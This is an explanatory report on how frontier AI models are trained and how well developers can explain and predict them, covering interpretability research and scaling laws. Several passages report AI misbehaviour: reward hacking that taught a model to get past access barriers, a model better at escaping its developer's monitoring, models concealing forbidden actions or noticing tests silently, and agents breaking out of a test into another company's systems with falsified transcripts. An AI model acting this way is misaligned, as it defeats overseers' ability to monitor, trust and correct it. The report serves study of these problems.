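# Do AI lab leaders understand the systems they build? How well insiders and outsiders predict what frontier models can do

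## How frontier models are made, and three senses of understanding them

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same models also write software, search the web and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train the models on an enormous amount of data instead of programming each ability, and then test them to find out what they can do.

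The heads of these companies admit that they do not fully understand their models. It is unclear whether the builders understand them well enough to know, before release, what a model can do and how it will behave, and whether insiders predict this any better than outsiders.

### From data to a released model

Programmers write the instructions behind every feature of an ordinary program, such as a word processor. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that passes information through layers of simple connected units. What it does depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes during training, and that the model picks up patterns no one coded. Alex Mallen of Redwood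 Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "you're sort of growing" a model, and that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they would in traditional software.

The developer still makes a great many choices. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, group them under four headings: the architecture (the form of the network, including its size), the data, the task, and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a score called the loss, which is high when the network does badly. The learning rule, in its simplest version, fits on one line:

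θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the model's weights, L is the loss, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and η sets how far. No term in the formula represents chess, chemistry or flattery. A model that becomes good at any of these does so by training on the data to reduce the loss, in a way the developer did not specify.

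Making a frontier model starts with collecting data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of it came from a web crawler, some from partner organisations and hired professionals, and some from OpenAI's own earlier models. The company filtered the collection for quality and safety, so it chose the contents in bulk, but nobody chose each sentence or could have read them all.

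The next stage is pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. Developers track the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and they can often forecast it from smaller runs using fitted formulas known as scaling laws. Forecasting the loss is different from forecasting which abilities the model will gain as the loss falls, and developers cannot simply choose those abilities.

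Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, they have it attempt tasks and reward the outputs that score well, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A forecast of pretraining loss therefore covers less of what determines a model's ability than it once did.

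In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the tasks and the reward, and gets whatever behaviour earns the reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's tests of the new models, describes how this can go wrong. Some training tasks, in which the model operated a computer through its screen, accidentally rewarded it for trying to get past access barriers. The model then did the same in test environments that did not have the flaw. An audit found that around half of the training environments of this type either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. Anthropic had tested the environments beforehand, but with older models too weak to find some of the shortcuts, and it had not rechecked the oldest environments after improving its tests. In effect, it had relied on too low an estimate of what the new model would be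 able to do.

Pre-release evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and behaviour, runs alongside training. Developers also test snapshots of the model saved at different points. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see more of the underlying ability. The developer chooses the tests, and they reveal only what testers thought to look for or happened to provoke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in the world.

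Companies use many models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent cases, and notes that a company may also never release a model. Definitions of "internal deployment" vary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term for models that do privileged work, such as AI research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models, and calls models that are merely not public "unreleased". Others count any use inside the company that made the model. The broader definition is more useful for asking who can predict what models can do, because any internal use gives staff experience that outsiders lack.

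*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this stage comes before and influences everything the public sees. If a company's best model speeds up its research or helps to select its training methods, private decisions about that model shape the next public one. Using the model this way may also widen the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a lab's best unreleased model and the best released ones. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 10 of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while only four expected public release. The group is small, and some participants pointed to pressures to release such models, mainly commercial ones.

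Developers can release the same model in more than one form. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable is open to general use, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. After release, developers watch how people use a model and keep adjusting it.

### Explaining, predicting, controlling

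"Understanding" a model can mean being able to explain why it gave a particular output, to predict what it will do, or to control it by changing or stopping what it does. Much of the disagreement about whether labs understand their systems comes from people switching between these meanings.

A harmless episode at OpenAI shows the difference between the three senses of understanding. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had not planned or foreseen the habit, and at that point could not say where it came from.

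OpenAI found the explanation several months later, after mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs from training and traced the problem to the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting, probably because later training reused text that the model had produced.

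By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it came out with the habit too. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. Anyone who had noticed the goblins could have written that instruction without knowing where they came from. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, which did require an explanation of the cause. The company's explanation was decent, but it came too late to serve as a prediction. It identifies the reward that caused the trouble but doesn't describe what changed inside the network.

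Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, make similar distinctions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that there is no single correct explanation of a neural network, because the right one depends on what the explanation is for. A description of how a network handles familiar inputs may fail on new ones, and an account that predicts well on new inputs may still not show what would happen if someone intervened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, states that people do not understand how neural networks work and do not reliably control what the networks do.

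Engineers have built and controlled machines before they could explain them. Steam engines were in use before thermodynamics explained how they worked, and Simon and colleagues point out that aircraft, too, were developed partly by trial and error and helped to motivate aerodynamic theory. So a lab that cannot explain its model is not necessarily reckless. The comparison is limited, though, because a builder of steam engines knew what the machine was for and could expect the next one of the same design to behave like the last. AI developers keep making models that differ from earlier ones, and they want to know about abilities that no earlier model had.

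People can also know a mechanism completely and still be unable to predict what it will produce, as with dice, which obey well-known physics. Simon and colleagues observe that nothing about the learning process in deep learning is hidden, because researchers can record every weight and every step of training. They attribute the difficulty to "complexity" rather than "opacity", since architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in ways that are hard to calculate. They are optimistic that a scientific theory is on its way, but the theory they expect would mainly describe coarse averages, as the physics of gases does without following each molecule. Such a theory could succeed at this and still not reveal whether a particular model will do something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, which is often what someone deciding on a release needs to know.

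### What a model can do and what it will do

Prediction divides further into predicting capability and predicting behaviour. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system is capable of something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system can have a capability without displaying it in a given test, so a poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a capability through better prompts, tools or further training.

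A system's behaviour depends on its tendencies, which some researchers call propensities, as well as its capabilities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that comparing a system's capabilities with a task's demands is not enough to predict what it will do. In the standard statistical model of a test, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the question's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. But with a tendency such as risk aversion, an adviser can fail by being too timid or too bold. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, and predicts success only when the system's tendency lies between them.

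This does improve predictions in some cases. One tendency studied in that work is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary information. Including it improved predictions on tests where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. The tools are still rough. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items for 28 propensities and another judge which range each item covered, without seeing the intended answer. The two models' ranges matched exactly on only 30.5% of items, though they were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

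Regulators also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code treats a model's capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and its propensities, such as lawlessness, as separate sources of risk.

Someone who had perfectly forecast the capabilities of two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, would still have had to guess how they would behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at escaping OpenAI's monitoring when testers told it to try. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks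 from inside the company, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Its capacity for harm had increased while its measured inclination to misbehave had fallen. Mythos 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported, but behaved slightly worse in the company's automated audit.

### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders are people with access to a lab's unreleased models and internal data. Everyone else is an outsider, including most academics, journalists and legislators. Insiders vary widely in what they know. A chief executive may know the launch plans and revenue figures, while an engineer may have read the training logs.

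METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates what the access includes. For a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the intermediate text that a model writes while working on a problem). Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. Outsiders normally get only summaries. For example, the highest option on the EU form on which OpenAI described its training data for Astra is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a reader cannot tell 11 trillion from 100 trillion.

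The public also learns about a model's capabilities late, at release or shortly afterwards, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper says it was unclear whether companies assessed models as thoroughly before using them internally as before releasing them. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits, and the result can block internal use.

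All this should make insiders better forecasters, and perhaps it does. But users' complaints prompted the search for the goblins, and Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents with its models. The comparison also depends on what counts as prediction. An employee who has worked with a model for two months and then predicts what the public will find in it is mostly reporting what they have already seen. Prediction in the stricter sense concerns a model that does not exist yet. Insiders have better data for this than outsiders, but they have no finished model to examine either.

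## What lab leaders say they understand, and what can be explained today

The lab leaders' admissions of ignorance do not all concede the same thing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest admission of what developers don't understand about their models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks some words over others, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes mistakes. He also wrote that because developers cannot see the mechanism, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. He conceded less about developers' control over their models. They can put filters on a model, but they find out about a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) only when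 someone discovers one that works.

By November 2026 Amodei was also conceding that Anthropic's alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company had therefore put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He added that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

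Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Geneva summit in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability," Axios reported. He was conceding only that the models' workings can't yet be fully explained. Writing about GPT-6 Astra in a September 2026 preview quoted by Axios, he said that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this." This second remark is about what powerful AI will do to the world. Developers could understand their systems fully and still not know that, just as the first carmakers understood every part of their engines but not all the consequences of cars.

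There is little record of what Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said on this subject. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs, lists him among the chief executives who acknowledged in 2025 that the field does not understand current AIs. It does not quote him, so it is unclear which sense of understanding he meant. According to Axios, his superior Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is hopeful that people will come to understand the machines better and find ways to control them.

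These admissions are believable mainly because researchers who study the inside of models say much the same. The speakers had little to lose by making them, since a chief executive who calls a product too powerful to understand is also advertising it. Amodei also used his essay to argue for export controls on chips and to announce that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

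### The claim that the problem was solved

Lawmakers have also heard the opposite. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, meaning that researchers could now follow a model's internal logic. It made the same claim to the UK Parliament. The firm concluded that this secured the integrity of open-source models, so the claim was directly relevant to whether those models needed safety rules.

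The claim was false. Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internals, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the claim "clearly incorrect", adding that he didn't much care about the issue. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have corrected the record with either government.

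More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed what the field still could not do. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and independent safety groups.

### What a full account would require

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing a complete explanation of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the aim was to break a network into components that people can interpret, then describe how they interact to produce behaviour. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, met this standard from the start. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its play.

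The makers of a neural network can read every number in it, but Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that the hard part is making sense of those numbers. Someone who asks how a car's differential works wants to hear about the gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be correct but useless. Researchers who study models have the equivalent of the answer about quantum fields and are looking for the equivalent of the one about gears.

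Researchers first looked at neurons, the network's individual units. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, that depends on the input. In image models, they found neurons that responded to wheels, and a car neuron that responded to wheels underneath a car body. In language models, most neurons responded to what Amodei calls "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

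If that is right, researchers have to untangle the concepts first. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. These features tend to match concepts a person would recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of the time. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

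Researchers then trace how features act on one another in chains called circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". As of 2025, Anthropic's researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

A partial explanation can be enough to fix a particular fault. In 2024 many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce looked at which activations were strong in a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, as it answered. Some of the strongest were related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or verse number. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses,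 the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same bug would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The poles come from the arithmetic. A neuron adds

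a · w

to the stream of information passing through the network, where w is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron and a is its activation. When a is negative the neuron subtracts w instead of adding it, which can serve a different purpose, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately.

Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored how interpretable the neurons in a one-layer model were, on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got zero. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the jump to 90% doesn't mean that interpretability improved fifty-fold.

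Cammarata suggests that neurons look messy because they grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to a random mixture of things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind the figures preliminary. He also warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

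Other work broadly supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found in January that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's computation with few parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron looked confusing when judged only by what activated it, because it fired for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the Gospel author. In both cases it was adding "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a weaker finding than Cammarata's, because it doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions.

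Knowing what each part of a model does is not enough to know what the whole model will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that only a small share of neurons matters for any given token. In one open model, they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts and switched off the rest, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models of different sizes, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation of a single token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is understandable.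 Average loss is also a lenient test, because a rare but dangerous behaviour would barely affect it.

All of these results come from models whose weights are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people outside the labs don't know whether the results hold for the labs' own models, whose designs are unpublished, although at least some of the work probably carries over.

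### From full explanation to safety work

The two best-known interpretability teams have stopped making a full explanation of models their top priority. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues). A year later, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year toward research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

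Part of the reason is that a complete account proved difficult, and the rest is that the work is urgent. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they work, and that is becoming less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide that they had done things they were not allowed to do, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Lindsey's team now looks for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in what models write, and traces unwanted behaviour to its causes.

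The newer tools are less rigorous but useful sooner. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes a set of activations in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards a closer match, so the description has to carry information about what is going on inside the model. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. This matters because the model's test results are supposed to predict its behaviour. But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and a fluent one may mislead, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

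Neurons are also useful but limited. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours planted in a model. Evidence from the neurons suggests that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

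Investigators may not be able to use interpretability methods in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report on the breach or in OpenAI's 51-page report. The outside investigators could not query the main model involved. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents, and METR judged that roughly 7% of those it evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

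In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan, likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic runs monitors based on its new tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques. Anthropic looks likely to miss the 2027 target unless "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

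Amodei's bet on an "MRI" for AI does not come due until 2030 at the earliest, and the work on neurons makes it look somewhat more promising than it did. But he also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, such AI could exist several years before the tools to examine it.

### Is ignorance of mechanism normal?

The companies' usual answer, as Axios summarises it, is that people don't need to understand a technology fully to tame it or trust it. This answer has a lot of merit, and there are precedents besides steam engines. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they produce unconsciousness. Henry notes that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still don't know what all of it does. Amodei's claim that the ignorance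 is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" goes too far. He himself compares training a model to growing a plant on a trellis, and farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

Anaesthetics are trustworthy because doctors have tested them in conditions very like those in which they are used. A patient gets a known dose for a known purpose, and one patient's response is a fair guide to the next patient's. The same reasoning works for a model with a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, but not for a general-purpose model, which people use for things that no tester thought of. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2021, in a passage that testingthewaters quotes, that years after a large model is trained, its creators and users still routinely discover capabilities they did not know it had.

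Even in good conditions, ruling out rare failures would take a very large number of tests. If a model fails with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a small threshold t, testers need about 3/t tests without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean tests, more than five times the roughly 54,000 simulated coding tasks that OpenAI ran on Astra. This calculation is valid only if the tests resemble later use and the model behaves the same way in both.

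The last condition is the weakest, because Opus 4.6 sometimes detected that it was being tested and gave no sign of it, which an anaesthetic can't do. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. The comparison with medicine is therefore a fair defence of using models that nobody can explain, but it gives little support for relying on tests alone when a model acts on its own with access to anything important. The law already restricts opaque models in some areas. Lenders, for example, must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps such models out of that work.

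### Do executives know less than their researchers?

Executives and researchers describe the general state of knowledge in the same way in public. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work," the same year as Altman's remark in Geneva. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, opens with the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally," which is also Amodei's position.

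There are a few signs that the executives follow the research. Amodei is a former researcher, and his essay explains superposition and circuits competently. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it. Interest in a paper during talks about a deal is weak evidence that he follows the research, though.

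The best counterevidence is the Andreessen Horowitz statement. Most of its known backers were investors and outsiders, but one signatory was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who was in a position to know that the claim about black boxes was wrong. Carmack's excuse suggests that some signatories never read that part. LeCun may not have read it either, so his signature may be weak evidence of what he knew.

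An executive can be right that nobody fully understands the models and still not know what the company's engineers learned last week about the newest one. Some staff say their leaders are out of touch, but nobody seems to have asked a lab's executives and the people who trained a particular model the same questions about it.

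## Predicting a model from smaller training runs

Developers cannot explain a frontier model, but they can forecast its pretraining loss quite well. They train a series of small models, measure how the loss falls as computing power rises, and extend the curve to a run thousands of times larger. If the curve looks poor, they can change the design before paying for the large run.

The loss is a model's average error in predicting each token of a test text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", does the same for every other token in the test text, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score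 −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and a perfect model would score zero.

### The scaling law for loss

In its simplest form, the scaling law for loss is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

C is the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which name a novelist will give the next character. The second term is the gap between the model's loss and E. The constant a sets the size of the gap, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

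To fit the law, developers train perhaps a dozen small models by the same recipe with different amounts of computing power. Moving E to the other side and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log a − b log C

which is a straight line. They look for the values of E, a and b that bring the line closest to the measured losses, and then extend it to the C they can afford.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, made such laws famous. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data. Their fit implies that b is about 0.15 if a developer splits its computing power between the two in the best way. Ten times the computing power then removes about 30% of the gap, and 10,000 times still leaves about a quarter of it. Returns diminish smoothly, which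 makes it possible to forecast the loss.

The floor, E, is the least certain part of the formula, because nobody can train a model with unlimited computing power to measure it. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 for their data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from the published charts, refitted the same formula, and got 1.82. Two curves with different floors can agree closely over the range of the small runs but diverge for larger ones.

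The scaling law also applies to only one training recipe. A developer who changes the architecture, cleans the data or finds a better learning rule has to train the small models again to fit a new curve with new constants.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. According to the report, staff fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from it. They measured loss on code from the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

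OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts in which the model's code works. Using models with at most one thousandth of the computing power, the company fitted

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where α and k play the parts of a and b above. There is no floor in this formula, since a perfect model would pass every time. Staff set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the group shown in the report, the third easiest, was very accurate. The other five went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

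This was impressive, but the 15 problems OpenAI left out matter most for anyone worried about new abilities. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so there is nothing to extrapolate. The method therefore works only for problems that small models already solve sometimes.

The report acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was "hindsight neglect", a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI also did not publish advance forecasts for the bar exam and the other professional tests that made GPT-4 famous.

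### Why loss does not fix capability

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If a model has probability p of getting each step right, it has probability p²⁰ of completing the task. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. A forecaster who predicted 95% per step when the model achieved 99% would be off by four points on each step and about 46 points on the whole task.

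Real agents differ somewhat from this because they can notice a mistake and go back, which raises the success rate, or misunderstand the task and so get every step wrong. The forecaster therefore needs to know how a model that does not exist yet will handle its own errors, which the loss curve doesn't show.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models could have the same loss even if one is worse at predicting text about chemistry and better at predicting punctuation.

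Even scores on multiple-choice tests, which need no long chain of steps, are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied the reasons in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. Using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, they traced the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a score, and found that each stage weakened the statistical link with computing power.

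Much of the predictability is lost at the stage where the correct answer is compared with the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it might have written. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 4% and the wrong one 5%. Its loss on the correct text is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Those probabilities vary considerably from model to model, and a scaling law for the correct answer doesn't predict them.

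### Do abilities appear abruptly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether some abilities are unpredictable in principle or only badly measured. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and large ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and noted that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

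Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score behaves like p²⁰ in the example above, and steady improvement in per-digit accuracy looks like a sudden leap. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the leaps in arithmetic mostly became gradual improvements. More than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

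That is a good argument about what happens inside the models, but it gives less reassurance about prediction. People who use a model to write software or break into a computer care about whether it succeeds, which is what the all-or-nothing score measures. To forecast that score, someone has to choose the right smooth measure in advance, which is much harder than choosing it afterwards, then measure it precisely in small models and know how it translates into success. Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that on some tasks models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother scores.

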